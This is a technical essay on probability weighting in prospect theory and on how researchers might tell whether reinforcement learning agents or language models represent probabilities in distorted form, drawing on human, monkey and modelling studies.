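# Whether Learned Agents Represent Probabilities in Distorted Form: Probability Weighting in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Language Models

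## Prospect theory, probability weighting and the question about learned agents

Probability weighting is a pattern in choices under risk in which the chooser acts as if some probabilities were larger or smaller than they are. Economists and psychologists have documented it in people for decades. It can also appear in artificial agents that learned their behaviour from rewards or from text, and researchers can examine the internal workings of those agents in ways they cannot with people.

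An agent choosing between a 10% chance of $100 and a sure sum might switch to the sure sum once it reaches about $19, even though the gamble pays only $10 on average. The agent may represent the chance as 19% and do everything after that correctly. It may represent the chance correctly but give it too much weight when combining it with the prize. Or it may handle the probability correctly but value money nonlinearly, so that $100 is worth ten times as much to it as $19. All of these agents switch at the same sum, and a distortion could enter at other stages as well. For a learned agent, the question is whether the network represents the probability itself in distorted form.

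### Gambles, utilities and prices

A gamble (also called a lottery or prospect) is a set of outcomes, each with a probability. Its expected value is the sum of each outcome multiplied by its probability, so a gamble with a 10% chance of $100 and a 90% chance of $0 has an expected value of 0.1 × $100 + 0.9 × $0 = $10. In expected utility theory, the classical account of rational choice under risk, a utility function u(x) gives the subjective worth of each outcome x, and the agent ranks gambles by the sum of p × u(x) over the outcomes, where p is the probability of x.

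The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure amount that an agent values as much as the gamble. If the agent's utility function is u(x) = √x, a 50% chance of $100 has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 = 5, which is the utility of a sure $25. The agent is risk averse because it values the gamble at less than its average payoff of $50. For a 10% chance of $100 to have a certainty equivalent of $19 without weighting the probability, the utility function has to be convex, roughly u(x) = x^1.39.

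Expected utility is linear in the probabilities, whatever the shape of u. Raising the chance of a prize from 10% to 11% adds as much expected utility as raising it from 99% to 100%. People's choices violate this linearity. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave 156 money managers two problems with payoffs that depended on how far the Dow Jones index would move by the next day. In the first, the managers could take $25,000 for sure or a bet that paid $25,000 if the index moved less than 30 points, nothing if it moved 30 to 35, and $75,000 if it moved more than 35. Most of them (68%) took the sure money. The second problem was the same except that both options paid nothing below 30 points, and 77% chose the bet. Both options lost the same $25,000 in the same circumstances, so under expected utility no one's preference should reverse, whatever their utility function.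 Yet 53% of the managers chose the sure $25,000 in the first problem and the bet in the second.

### The parts of prospect theory

In *Prospect Theory*, Kahneman and Tversky (1979) still multiplied each outcome's worth by a weight and added the results, but they changed how both the worth and the weight are determined. Outcomes count as gains or losses relative to a reference point, usually what the person has now, rather than as final states of wealth. A value function v(x), prospect theory's version of the utility function, is concave for gains and convex for losses, so each further dollar gained or lost matters less. It is also steeper for losses than for gains, which is called loss aversion. A weighting function w(p), with w(0) = 0 and w(1) = 1, replaces the probability p.

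Their evidence for w at low probabilities came from choices such as one between a 0.1% chance of 5,000 and a sure 5. Both have the same expected value, but 72% of 72 respondents preferred the long shot. When the amounts were losses, 83% preferred a sure loss of 5 to a 0.1% chance of losing 5,000. If the value function is concave for gains, 5,000 is worth less than 1,000 times as much as 5, so a preference for the long shot implies that the weight on 0.1% is greater than 0.001.

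Most later work borrows its numbers from Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 paper. A computer showed each of 25 graduate students a gamble next to seven sure amounts, and the student marked which amounts were better than the gamble. The student then did the same with a finer set of seven. The researchers inferred the certainty equivalent from these choices, as the midpoint between the lowest accepted and the highest rejected amount, rather than asking for it directly. The median fit for the value function was v(x) = x^0.88 for gains and −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses. The raw answers also showed loss aversion, as the median student accepted a coin toss that could lose $100 only if it could win at least $202.

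For the weighting function they used a form with one parameter:

w(p) = p^g / (p^g + (1 − p)^g)^(1/g)

When g = 1, w(p) = p. The median estimate of g was 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. Using the value for gains, the two powers at p = 0.1 are 0.1^0.61 = 0.245 and 0.9^0.61 = 0.938. Their sum is 1.183, and 1.183^(1/0.61) = 1.318, so w(0.1) = 0.245 / 1.318, or about 0.19. At p = 0.9 the denominator is the same, so w(0.9) = 0.938 / 1.318, or about 0.71. An even chance has a weight of 0.42. The function overweights small probabilities and underweights large ones, a pattern called inverse-S weighting.

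Together with the value function, this shape predicts that people will gamble on unlikely gains and insure against unlikely losses, but play safe with likely gains and take risks to escape likely losses. Of the 25 students, 22 showed the full fourfold pattern.

The $19 in the opening example is 100 × w(0.1), which assumes that value is linear in money. With the exponent of 0.88 included, the predicted price drops to about $15. The actual data are messier than either figure suggests, and 0.61 should not be treated as a universal constant. The students' median price for a 10% chance of $50 was $9, or 18% of the prize, while the median parameters predict about $7.40. For a 10% chance of $200 it was $20, exactly the expected value. Tversky and Kahneman noticed that prices rose a little more slowly than stakes and treated this as a slight departure from their power function. They also recommended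 the formula only for probabilities between about 0.05 and 0.95, since people may greatly overweight a very small chance or ignore it.

Two other formulas are common. *The Probability Weighting Function* (Prelec, 1998) derives w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^a) from axioms, with a between 0 and 1. This curve always crosses the diagonal at 1/e, about 0.37. The linear-in-log-odds form is ln(w/(1 − w)) = k ln(p/(1 − p)) + (1 − k) ln(p₀/(1 − p₀)), where k below 1 gives the inverse-S shape and p₀ is the probability that the weighting leaves unchanged.

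### Rank dependence

Applying w to each probability separately can give absurd values when a gamble has more than one prize. Suppose a gamble pays $100 with probability 0.1 and $99 otherwise. An agent with linear value would give these outcomes weights of 0.19 and 0.71, and so value the gamble at about $89, even though it never pays less than $99. The value is too low because the weights add up to only 0.90.

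Letting an outcome's weight depend on its rank fixes this. For two positive outcomes, the better one gets w(p) and the worse one gets 1 − w(p). The gamble is now worth 0.19 × $100 + 0.81 × $99, or a bit over $99. Kahneman and Tversky already used this rule in 1979, in a different form, for gambles whose outcomes are all gains. In their form, the agent treats the smaller gain as certain and multiplies only the difference between the two gains by w(p). The 1992 version, cumulative prospect theory, extends the rule to any number of outcomes, treating gains and losses separately. The weight of a gain is w(probability of doing at least this well) minus w(probability of doing strictly better).

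Tversky and Kahneman illustrate this with a die roll in which the player wins the number shown in dollars if it is even and loses that amount if it is odd. Each winning number has a probability of 1/6, or about 0.167. With g = 0.61, the weight on $6 is w(1/6) = 0.24. The weight on $4 is w(1/3) − w(1/6), about 0.10, and the weight on $2 is w(1/2) − w(1/3), about 0.08. The three wins are equally likely, but only the best one gets a weight greater than its probability.

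If a learned agent behaves in this rank-dependent way, its decision weight for an outcome depends on what else the gamble could pay, not only on that outcome's probability. A distorted internal code for cumulative probabilities, such as the probability of winning at least $4, could produce this pattern, but a code that turned every 0.167 into the same wrong number could not.

### Is the weight a belief?

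Kahneman and Tversky, who founded prospect theory, wrote that decision weights "are not probabilities" and should not be read as degrees of belief. In their example of a fair coin, someone who is indifferent between betting on heads and betting on tails evidently thinks the chance of each is one half, but the decision weight inferred from that person's choices is likely to be below 0.5. They therefore distinguished overweighting, a property of decision weights, from overestimation, where someone thinks a rare event is more common than it is. They assumed, without testing it, that respondents to their own problems took the stated probabilities at face value, and they noted that both effects may operate together outside the laboratory.

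Overestimation does occur with no gamble in sight. In the experiment in *Automatic and Fast Encoding of Representational Uncertainty*, 22 people watched sequences of displays and reported the relative frequency in the last one. Most of them gave answers that were too high for small frequencies and too low for large ones, the same inverse-S shape, although there was no prize to weigh. (A few showed the opposite shape.)

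Frydman and Jin (2023), in *On the Source and Instability of Probability Weighting*, propose that people value gambles linearly in perceived probability, but that their perception of probability is distorted. In their model, the brain encodes the true probability p as a noisy signal. Because its capacity is limited, it encodes the probabilities it expects to meet most often more precisely. It then combines the signal with those expectations by Bayes' rule. The average estimate is a nonlinear function of p, and its shape changes with the person's expectations.

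To test this, they recruited 750 people online, of whom 532 remained after exclusions. Participants priced gambles that paid $25 with some probability and otherwise nothing. The groups being compared saw different ranges of probabilities in the first thirty trials, then the same six test trials. For intermediate test probabilities, people who had seen extreme probabilities raised their price by $0.18 for each extra percentage point, compared with $0.30 for people who had seen intermediate ones. A similar effect appeared for low test probabilities, but for high ones the estimate was smaller and not clearly different from zero.

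This is a problem for any theory with one fixed w, but it doesn't show that the perception is distorted. Frydman and Jin computed "perceived probability" by dividing each price by $25, which assumes that nothing nonlinear happens between perceiving and pricing (they did check that the result holds with curved utility). The prices alone cannot distinguish distorted perception from correct perception followed by a weight that adapts to recent experience.

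### Two kinds of learned agent

A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error. It observes the state of its environment, acts, collects rewards, and adjusts its policy (the rule that maps states to actions) to collect more. The classical aim is to maximise the expected sum of rewards, so the objective has no probability weighting function w and is linear in reward.

Designers can deliberately build a weighting function w into an agent's training objective. In *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning*, Lepel and Barakat (2024) train agents on an objective with a reference point, separate utilities for gains and losses, and a weighting function over cumulative probabilities. Their algorithm samples runs, sorts them by total reward, and uses the slope of w to set how strongly each run counts in the next update. An agent trained to do well on this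 objective should act as if it overweights rare outcomes, but the procedure doesn't require its network to represent a 10% chance as 19%. The policy may just have learned the behavior that the distorted objective rewards.

Language models are networks trained to predict the next piece of text, then usually trained further to act as assistants. Nobody has to give them a utility function or a w, but their training text comes from people, who have both. In *LLM economicus?*, Ross, Kim and Lo (2024) gave GPT-4 and other models of that generation gambles as written prompts, worked out certainty equivalents from repeated answers, and fitted the 1992 value and weighting functions to them. The fitted w describes the model's choices, just as it did the graduate students' choices, but it doesn't show whether the network represents the stated probability correctly.

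To find out, researchers have to look at activations, the numbers a network's units produce when processing an input. An internal probability code is a pattern of activations that varies with the probability of an outcome and that later computations can use. The readout is the agent's own later computation that turns this code into an estimate, a value or a choice.

Researchers have a few standard tools for this. A probe is a simple model, often a linear regression, fitted to predict a quantity such as p from the activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the agent uses it. Activation patching tests whether the agent uses the information. Researchers run the network on a gamble with a 10% chance and again with a 20% chance, copy some activations from one run into the other, and see whether the price changes. Steering means adding a chosen direction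 to the activations, such as one that seems to represent "more likely", and observing how behaviour changes.

### Description and experience

How the agent gets the probability also matters. In a decision from description, someone states it, as in "10% chance of $100". In a decision from experience, the agent must learn it from sampled outcomes. Prospect theory experiments with stated odds are decisions from description, and so are the prompts in the study by Ross and colleagues. Reinforcement learning agents mostly make decisions from experience. Those in Lepel and Barakat's paper, for example, know neither the reward function nor how the environment moves from state to state, and learn only from sampled runs. Either type of agent can face either type of decision, however, since a researcher can give a reinforcement learning agent a stated probability as an input or list past draws in a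 language model's prompt.

When an agent learns from experience, errors can also arise in estimating the probabilities, before any weighting. *Prefrontal mechanisms combining rewards and beliefs in human decision-making* reports a study of people choosing between two bandits (slot machines with unknown odds). In its distortion model, the chooser infers the reward probabilities from past outcomes and then misrepresents them according to the log-odds formula.

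Small samples can produce behavior that looks like probability weighting even when an agent doesn't misrepresent probabilities. An agent that has tried the 10% gamble ten times has a 35% chance (0.9^10) of never having seen the $100. If it hasn't seen the $100 and relies on the frequencies it observed, it will value the gamble at zero. An observer who knows the true odds would then conclude that it underweights rare events, even though its weighting function w could be linear. So for agents that learn from experience, choices have to be compared first with the outcome frequencies they met in training, which can differ considerably from the odds programmed into the environment.

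## What it means for an internal probability code to be distorted

Suppose an agent is given the correct odds, or has seen enough outcomes to estimate them well, but still prices a 10% chance of $100 at $19, which is $9 above its expected value. The extra $9 can arise at four steps. The agent turns the probability p into a pattern of activations m (encoding), recovers an estimate p̂ from that pattern (decoding), combines the estimate with the payoff x to get a value w(p̂) × u(x) (weighting), and turns that value into a price or a choice (the choice rule, which usually includes some randomness).

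| Where the distortion enters | What happens to a 10% chance of $100 | What the agent answers if someone asks for the probability |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding | "10%" produces the activations that belong to 19% | About 19% |
| Decoded estimate | "10%" produces its own proper activations, but the readout turns them into 0.19 | About 19%, if the answer uses the same readout |
| Weighting | The estimate is 0.10, and the agent multiplies the $100 by 0.19 | 10% |
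| Choice rule | The value is $10, and noise in answering pushes the average price up | 10%, give or take noise |

The choice rule belongs in the table because noise does not average out when the answers have a floor and a ceiling. Suppose an agent values every gamble at exactly its expected value but, on one question in five, names a random price between $0 and $100. Its mean price is 0.8 × $10 + 0.2 × $50 = $18 for a 10% chance of $100, and $82 for a 90% chance. These prices look like overweighting of small probabilities and underweighting of large ones, even though the agent handles probability perfectly. Its median price would not change, so it matters whether a researcher reports the mean or the median. Not all randomness has this effect. If the agent chooses between the gamble and a sure sum, and its error rate depends only on the difference in value, it will still choose each equally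 often when the sure sum equals the gamble's true certainty equivalent.

### Three things called probability in a language model

For language models, the word "probability" can mean three different things. Suppose a prompt offers a choice between a 10% chance of $100 and a sure $19. The 10% is a stated probability, a number in the text. The model may also have its own belief about how likely something is, for example that whoever is offering the gamble will pay. It also assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that it could output next, so it might assign 0.6 to the answer "gamble".

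Each has a different standard of error. A code for the stated probability is accurate if the model can recover the stated 10% from it. A belief should fit the evidence, so a model that treats a stated 10% as 7% because the offer seems unreliable may be making no mistake, even though its choices would look like underweighting. The 0.6 on "gamble" is the rate at which the model will pick that answer, so it belongs with the choice rule and doesn't estimate anything in the gamble.

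Sampling software outside the network can also distort the token probabilities. It divides the model's raw token scores by a number called the temperature before converting them into probabilities. If "yes" and "no" are the only candidates, sampling at a temperature of 2 produces "yes" 25% of the time when the model gives it a probability of 0.1, and 75% of the time when the model gives it 0.9. A researcher who took the frequency of "yes" as the model's belief would find an inverse-S curve that the temperature setting had created.

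### A curved code is not yet a distorted one

A temperature of 2 halves the log-odds, and an agent can also halve them internally. Suppose an agent stores a probability p as its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), so that 0.1 becomes −2.2, 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.9 becomes 2.2. This code is a strongly curved function of probability. Going from 1% to 2% raises it by 0.70, while going from 50% to 51% raises it by only 0.04.

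If an agent stores probabilities as log-odds, an exact decoder recovers 0.1 from −2.2, and the agent behaves as if it had stored the probability itself. A second agent with identical activations will misjudge probabilities if its decoder halves the log-odds before converting back. That decoder turns −2.2 into −1.1 and returns 0.25 instead of 0.1, and it returns 0.75 instead of 0.9. Its outputs follow the linear-in-log-odds formula with k = 0.5 and p₀ = 0.5, which gives an inverse-S curve.

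A third agent could store half the log-odds and decode with the ordinary inverse. It would behave exactly like the agent with the halving decoder. Storing half the log-odds only changes the scale, so a decoder that doubled the stored number would recover p exactly. An observer might still call this agent's code distorted and its decoder sound, but that judgment assumes the ordinary inverse is the correct readout. An invertible code can be distorted only relative to a readout.

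It can still make sense to attribute a distortion to the code when several later computations share it. If a stated 10% produces the activation pattern that the network otherwise forms for 25%, and every later computation treats it as 25%, then the error arises before any of them. The code may also lose information. If 1% and 4% produce the same activations, no readout can tell them apart.

A probe is a decoder that the researcher supplies, so its results may not reflect how the agent itself reads the code. In both of the first two agents, a flexible probe will recover 0.1 from the log-odds code and a strictly linear one will find curvature, even though one agent acts on 0.25 and the other makes no errors. It is useful to know whether a language model's code for numbers is straight or curved, but that doesn't establish whether the model misjudges probabilities. Activation tests therefore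 have to involve the agent's own readout.

### Noisy codes and best guesses

The agents above store p exactly. If the code is noisy, even the best possible decoder will make systematic errors, and Tong, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function*, argue that this is where the human curve comes from. In their model the internal signal is

m = F(p) + ε

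where F is an increasing function and ε is normally distributed noise with variance σ². How well the signal separates neighbouring probabilities depends on how steep F is compared with the noise, which the Fisher information measures:

J(p) = F′(p)² / σ²

Its square root is the encoding precision, which Tong and colleagues call encoding resources. The decoder uses F, the properties of the noise, and a prior, which describes how common each probability is expected to be. It minimizes mean squared error by estimating p as the posterior mean, the average of all values of p that could have produced m, weighted by how plausible each is.

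On average the estimate still misses the true p. When the noise is small, the bias is approximately

A₁ · sign(0.5 − p)/√J(p) + (1 − A₂) · d/dp [1/J(p)] + (1 − A₃) · [1/J(p)] · d/dp [ln prior(p)]

where the A factors are close to zero except near 0 and 1.

The A₁ term is boundary regression. Probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1, so near either end there is more room for error towards the middle, and the estimate shifts that way. The A₂ term is likelihood repulsion, which pushes estimates away from regions where the code is precise and towards regions where it is less precise. The last term, prior attraction, pulls estimates towards probabilities that are common under the decoder's prior, and the pull is stronger where the code is less precise.

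Repulsion, the least intuitive of these, can be illustrated with the log-odds code. Suppose the true probability is 0.1 and the noise has a standard deviation σ of half a log-odds unit. A signal half a unit too low corresponds to 0.063 and one half a unit too high to 0.155, so the upward error is larger. A flat prior adds to this, because more of the probability scale lies on the side towards the middle. The repulsion for this code is 2σ²p(1 − p)(1 − 2p), which is 0.036 here, so the average estimate of 0.1 is about 0.136. By symmetry, the average estimate of 0.9 is about 0.864. The bias is zero at 0.5 and shrinks again towards 0 and 1. The average estimates therefore follow an inverse-S curve, even though the code is correct on average and the decoder is optimal.

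If the prior matches the environment, the estimates are calibrated in the sense that the true probability averages 0.136 across all the occasions when the decoder returns 0.136. Experimenters find an error only because they fix the true probability at 0.1 and average the estimates.

Tong and colleagues also use the decomposition in reverse, to infer the code from behaviour. Boundary regression can't be the main cause of the human weighting curve, because it is strongest at the ends of the scale, where the curve returns to the correct values. Repulsion pushes low probabilities up and high ones down only if precision is U-shaped, with peaks near 0 and 1. They call this shape a necessary consequence of the inverse-S pattern, which is slightly too strong because the argument sets the prior aside. A prior concentrated around 0.5 would also pull small probabilities up and large ones down, though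 whether it does so in people is an empirical question.

One reason for this shape is that people perceive quantities roughly by their ratios. If someone encodes the numbers of black and white dots on separate logarithmic scales, the difference between the two signals is the log-odds of black, slightly flattened when nearly all the dots are one color.

This account does not apply directly to most trained networks, because they have no internal noise when they run. The same input gives the same activations every time. Noisy or scarce training data could still cause this kind of repulsion indirectly, by training the readout to give less extreme estimates, but that would need evidence.

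### The tests on people

Tong and colleagues reanalysed data from 86 people who saw brief displays of 200 to 600 black and white dots and estimated the share of one colour by clicking on a scale. They fitted several versions of the model to each person's data. In the most flexible version, the encoding and the prior could take any smooth shape on a grid of 200 points. The fitted precision peaked sharply near 0 and 1, although nothing in the fitting required this. A version with equal precision everywhere fitted badly near 0 and 1 even though its prior was just as flexible, so adjusting the prior could not substitute for U-shaped precision.

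Two further data sets involved gambles. In one, 75 people priced 165 gambles with two outcomes each. In the other, 153 people made 187,150 choices. The fitted precision was U-shaped in both, and the flexible version fitted best.

However, part of the statistical comparison looks unreliable. Tong and colleagues report two scores, one of which is the corrected Akaike criterion, which is supposed to penalise a model for its parameters. Its formula has n − k − 1 in a denominator, where n is the number of trials and k the number of parameters. They count 406 parameters for the flexible version in the pricing task, where no one completed more than 330 trials. The denominator is then negative, so the formula as printed rewards the extra parameters. The same happens for 24 of the 86 people in the dot task. Tong and colleagues describe their parameter count as conservative, but for these people it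 favours the flexible version. Their other score, prediction of held-out trials, doesn't have this problem, and the flexible version did better on it too.

The gamble results also depend on the assumption that the distortion is already present in the decoded probability. To fit the prices, Tong and colleagues used a power utility function to infer the weight each price implied, then treated that weight as a decoded probability. An accurate estimate followed by a curved weighting function w would yield the same weights. The dot task avoids this problem because it has no payoff.

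They ran one new experiment, which separates the prior from the encoding. Twenty-six people did the dot task, but the proportions now clustered around two values on either side of 0.5. If people learn the new prior, their estimates should move towards the nearer cluster, and they did. The fitted prior had two peaks in the right places while the fitted precision stayed U-shaped. In this case, then, the distortion changed within a session and the inferred code kept its shape. (It is only an inferred code. Nobody recorded any neural activity.)

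### Limited scales and efficient codes

Zhang, Ren and Maloney (2020), in *The bounded rationality of probability distortion*, had already combined a log-odds code with noise, but on a scale of limited length. In their bounded log-odds model, the observer converts p to log-odds, cuts off anything outside a chosen range, and maps that range onto a fixed, noisy internal scale. A narrower range spreads probabilities further apart on the scale, so noise causes smaller errors. Letter frequencies in written English, for example, run from about 0.13 for e to 0.0013 for z, and someone estimating them can devote the whole scale to that range. The decoder then shifts the signal towards an anchor, moving it further where the encoding is less reliable, and converts the result back to a probability.

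The cut-off distorts the code in the strict sense because it destroys information. If the range ends at −3, every probability below about 0.047 produces the same signal apart from noise, so the agent can't tell 1% from 4%, even with an exact decoder.

Zhang and colleagues had 75 people price gambles and judge proportions of dots, using the same eleven probabilities in each task. They then compared 12 models that differed in whether they used the cut-off and the log-odds scale, and in the form of the final correction. The full bounded model had the best total score in both tasks. About 10% of the participants showed the opposite, S-shaped curve, so "the human weighting function" averages over people who differ a good deal.

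Tong and colleagues' fits suggest that the bounded model's code is roughly right but its decoder is too simple. When they kept a bounded log-odds encoding but allowed any prior, the model fit the dot judgements about as well as the fully flexible version. The single anchor does worse because it can pull estimates towards only one point, while people who saw two clusters shifted their estimates towards both.

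Under efficient coding, by contrast, the precision of the code depends on experience. Frydman and Jin model the code as n units that are each either on or off. The chance that a unit is on is sin²(πG(p)/2), where G(p) is the share of the prior that lies below p, and the signal is the number of units that are on. This rule maximises the information the signal carries about p. It also makes precision proportional to the prior, as Tong and colleagues show. Precision would then be U-shaped only if people expected mostly extreme probabilities. But Frydman and Jin found that, at the start of their experiment, the average participant expected intermediate probabilities more than extreme ones.

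The two accounts also disagree about what happens when experience changes, and each has experimental support. If the common probabilities form two clusters, a stable code with a new prior should pull estimates towards the clusters, making responses steeper in the gap between them. A matched code, whose precision has moved to the clusters, should make responses in the gap flatter. In the dot experiment, people's estimates moved towards the clusters, the opposite of what a matched code predicts. But in Frydman and Jin's pricing experiment, participants who had met mostly extreme probabilities gave flatter responses in the middle, as a matched code predicts. Frydman and Jin say that an adaptive encoding is crucial to their model's main predictions. The results may differ because one group judged dots by eye and the other read printed percentages. It's still unclear whether experience reshapes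 the human code or only the prior.

If Frydman and Jin are also right that valuation is linear in perceived probability, there is no separate w, and a weighting function fitted to choices measures the average decoded estimate directly.

### From choices to the code

It is tempting to go straight from "the choices show inverse-S weighting" to "the code is distorted". Written out, the inference needs four premises:

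1. The pattern in the choices reflects a weighting function, and not curved utility, unlucky samples or random answers.
2. That weighting function is the agent's estimate of the probability, and nothing bends the value afterwards.
3. The estimate is off because of the code, and not because of the readout.
4. The code stays the same from one task to the next, so that a curve measured in one place describes the agent.

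Careful experiments can often establish that a weighting function exists. They need enough different payoffs to estimate utility, a record of the outcomes the agent has encountered, and a check for random answers.

People show the same kind of curve when they judge dots and have nothing to win, which gives some support to the claim that the weight is an estimate of probability. But Khaw, Li and Woodford (2022), in *Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes*, point out a flaw in experiments that keep the prize fixed. If every gamble pays $25, expected value is 25 times the probability p. An agent with a noisy sense of p then gives the same answers as one that knows p exactly, calculates the expected value correctly and retrieves the result with noise. They were discussing other studies, but the same flaw applies to Frydman and Jin's $25 gambles.

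Khaw and colleagues varied the payoff and the probability independently. Twenty-eight people bid on each gamble several times, so the researchers could measure the scatter in their bids as well as the average. Separate noise in the probability and the payoff explained the bids much better than noise in the expected value calculated from them. The best model had noise in the probability, in the payoff and in the scale on which people chose their bids. So imprecise coding of probability contributed to the pattern but did not produce it alone.

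The economist Ryan Oprea asked people to price a guaranteed fraction of a sum, such as 10% of $100 for certain, and found a pattern of over- and undervaluation very close to the one for gambles. The task involved no risk and no probability to represent, so the pattern is hard to explain by anything specific to probability. An agent that misprices 10% of a sure $100 might have trouble with percentages in general, or with multiplying, and a language model could easily have either problem.

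Brain recordings don't settle whether probability itself is encoded in distorted form. In *A neuronal prospect theory model in the brain reward circuitry*, the activity of individual neurons in monkeys looking at lotteries fits a product of utility and a weighting function that is concave, not inverse-S. Since these neurons respond to the combined value, the distortion could have entered at any stage up to that point. According to the same paper, human imaging studies have conflicting results on whether the striatum, a region involved in reward, responds to probability linearly.

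The weakest step is attributing the fault to the code rather than the readout. The agents with log-odds codes can have identical activations but different weighting curves, and in Tong and colleagues' model the curve appears even though neither the code nor the readout is defective. Fitting models to choices often can't even identify which quantity the agent distorts. For example, in the distortion model of *Prefrontal mechanisms combining rewards and beliefs in human decision-making*, the reward probabilities are linear combinations of the person's beliefs about the hidden state of the task, so one could equally apply the distortion to those beliefs.

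### Monkeys whose distortion reversed

The remaining premise is that the code stays the same across tasks. Studies of people give reasons to doubt it. Zhang and colleagues describe earlier work in which the same participants showed inverse-S weighting for ordinary gambles but tended towards an S-shape in a mathematically equivalent movement task. *Probability Distortions Reflect Boundary Repulsions* (Bedi, 2025) reports that adding a boundary at 0.5 to the context produced a double curve and shifted people's valuations by about 15%.

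The clearest case comes from *Probability Distortion Depends on Choice Sequence in Rhesus Monkeys* (Ferrari-Toniolo, Bujold and Schultz, 2019), in which two macaques learned to read bars on a screen. A bar's vertical position showed how much juice was on offer, and its width showed the probability of getting it. After more than 10,000 practice trials with one option at a time, the monkeys chose between sure amounts of juice and gambles that paid either 0.5 ml or nothing. In some sessions, the gambles came in random order. In others, the researchers repeated one gamble against various sure amounts until they had measured its certainty equivalent, before moving to the next. The bars and timing were the same in both kinds of session.

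Both monkeys overweighted low probabilities and underweighted high ones when the gambles were mixed, and did the reverse when the gambles were repeated. Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues estimated utility at the same time, and only the weighting parameter changed consistently in both animals. They also checked whether the monkeys had simply stopped attending to a gamble that never changed, and found no sign of it. In one monkey, later choices between pairs of gambles differed depending on which kind of session had come before, even though these pairs were always presented in mixed order.

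A fixed code with a fixed readout and a fixed w can't make the curve flip, because the same bar would have to stand for too high a value in one session and too low a value in the other. A prior that adapts should shrink the distortion in a repeated block, since it can centre on a probability that never changes, but it gives no obvious reason for the curve to flip.

Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues suggest that past outcomes explain why choices differ between sessions that repeat a gamble and sessions that mix gambles. In a repeated block, a 10% gamble mostly follows its own losses, which lower its value, while a 90% gamble mostly follows its own wins, which raise its value. In a mixed sequence, a 10% gamble mostly follows better gambles and a 90% gamble mostly follows worse ones, so the first gains value and the second loses it. In their model, each gamble starts at its true expected value,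 then gains about 0.004 ml after a win or loses the same amount after a loss. Probability and utility are both linear. With a single set of parameters, the simulated choices reproduced the difference between the two kinds of session.

The simulation shows that an agent with undistorted probabilities can produce either an inverse-S or an S-shaped curve, depending on the order of the gambles. It doesn't prove that the monkeys had accurate probability codes. Prospect theory still fitted their individual choices better, although it needed separate parameters for each condition. Both shapes also appeared when the researchers analysed trials after wins and trials after losses separately, so the most recent outcome can't be the whole cause. The study also tested only two monkeys.

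The same check is easy to run on a learned agent. This effect can arise in a reinforcement learning agent that keeps updating its values during testing, or in a language model that sees a series of gambles and their outcomes in a single conversation. Freezing the agent's learning, or starting a new conversation for each gamble, removes the effect.

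## Separating probability weighting from curved utility in choices

Inferring an agent's internal code from its choices assumes that those choices reflect a probability weighting function. Curved utility is the hardest alternative to rule out, because it predicts exactly the same choices for the simplest gambles.

### Two agents that set the same prices

If u(0) = 0, a gamble that pays x with probability p and otherwise nothing has the value w(p) × u(x). Raising both functions to the same positive power c changes this value to w(p)^c × u(x)^c, which is the old value raised to the power c. Raising positive numbers to a positive power doesn't change their order, so an agent with the new functions ranks all of these gambles as the old one did. This includes sure amounts, because w(1) is still 1.

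Suppose a curved-utility agent has u(x) = √x and w(p) = p, and a weighting agent has the squares of these functions, u(x) = x and w(p) = p². For a 50% chance of $100, the curved-utility agent gets 0.5 × 10 = 5, the utility of a sure $25. The weighting agent gets 0.25 × $100 = $25. Both treat any chance p of any prize x as equivalent to a sure p² × x, so researchers cannot distinguish them with any number of single-prize gambles. Similarly, when researchers summarise a trained network's risk attitude as an exponent on probability, an exponent on reward would fit its single-prize choices equally well.

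Inverse-S weighting has the same problem in a milder form. One agent might have linear utility and Prelec's weighting function with a = 0.74, which gives an even chance a weight of 0.47 and crosses the diagonal at 0.37. Raising both functions to the power 0.8 produces a second agent, with u(x) = x^0.8 and a weighting function that gives an even chance a weight of 0.54 and crosses at 0.65. The two agents set identical prices for every single-prize gamble, so those prices can't show whether an agent overweights or underweights an even chance. They can still show that w isn't linear, because no power turns this curve into w(p) = p.

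Adding a second prize makes the two agents value the gamble differently. Suppose it pays $100 or $36 at even odds. The curved-utility agent computes an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8, so it values the gamble at $64. With rank dependence, the weighting agent puts 0.25 on the better prize and the remaining 0.75 on the worse one, so it values the gamble at $25 + $27 = $52.

Together with the single-prize prices, a price of $52 rules out linear weighting. If w were linear, the single-prize prices would require u to be √x, which gives $64. The $52 price alone would prove little, since some other utility function with linear weighting could produce it.

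### Measuring utility without knowing the weights

That argument relied on knowing the price of every single-prize gamble without error. Wakker and Deneffe (1996), in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown*, found a more practical way to measure utility, the tradeoff method. The researcher fixes a probability p, two reference amounts r < R, and a starting amount x₀ larger than both. The agent then has to name the x₁ that makes these two gambles equally good:

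- x₁ with probability p, otherwise r
- x₀ with probability p, otherwise R

The agent loses R − r in one event and has to say how much more it needs in the other to make up for it. Under rank dependence, its answer means that

w(p) × [u(x₁) − u(x₀)] = (1 − w(p)) × [u(R) − u(r)]

The researcher then replaces x₀ with x₁ and asks for an x₂. The right-hand side is the same as before, so u(x₂) − u(x₁) equals u(x₁) − u(x₀), whatever w(p) is. Repeating this step gives a standard sequence, a series of amounts equally spaced in utility.

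With p = 0.5, r = $0, R = $16 and x₀ = $100, the two agents answer as follows.

| Agent | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curved utility (u = √x, w = p) | $196 | $324 | $484 | $96, $128, $160 |
| Weighting (u = x, w = p²) | $148 | $196 | $244 | $48, $48, $48 |

If the steps grow, utility is concave, and if they are equal, it is linear. The weighting function changes the size of the weighting agent's steps, which would be $16 without it, but not whether they are equal.

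The cancellation requires all the x amounts to be on the same side of R and r. If the sequence passed through R, the better and worse prizes would swap, and the weight on the x amount would change from w(p) to 1 − w(1 − p). Under prospect theory, the amounts must also be all gains or all losses.

The calculation never uses the value of p. Wakker and Deneffe point out that an event of unknown probability will do, or even the word "probably", as long as the agent gives it the same weight every time. This is useful for reinforcement learning agents that have learned the odds from experience, since the researcher doesn't need to know the agent's estimate. However, the amounts increase with each step, and a trained agent may respond erratically to rewards larger than any it received in training. The researcher has to choose reference amounts that keep the sequence within the range of rewards used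 in training.

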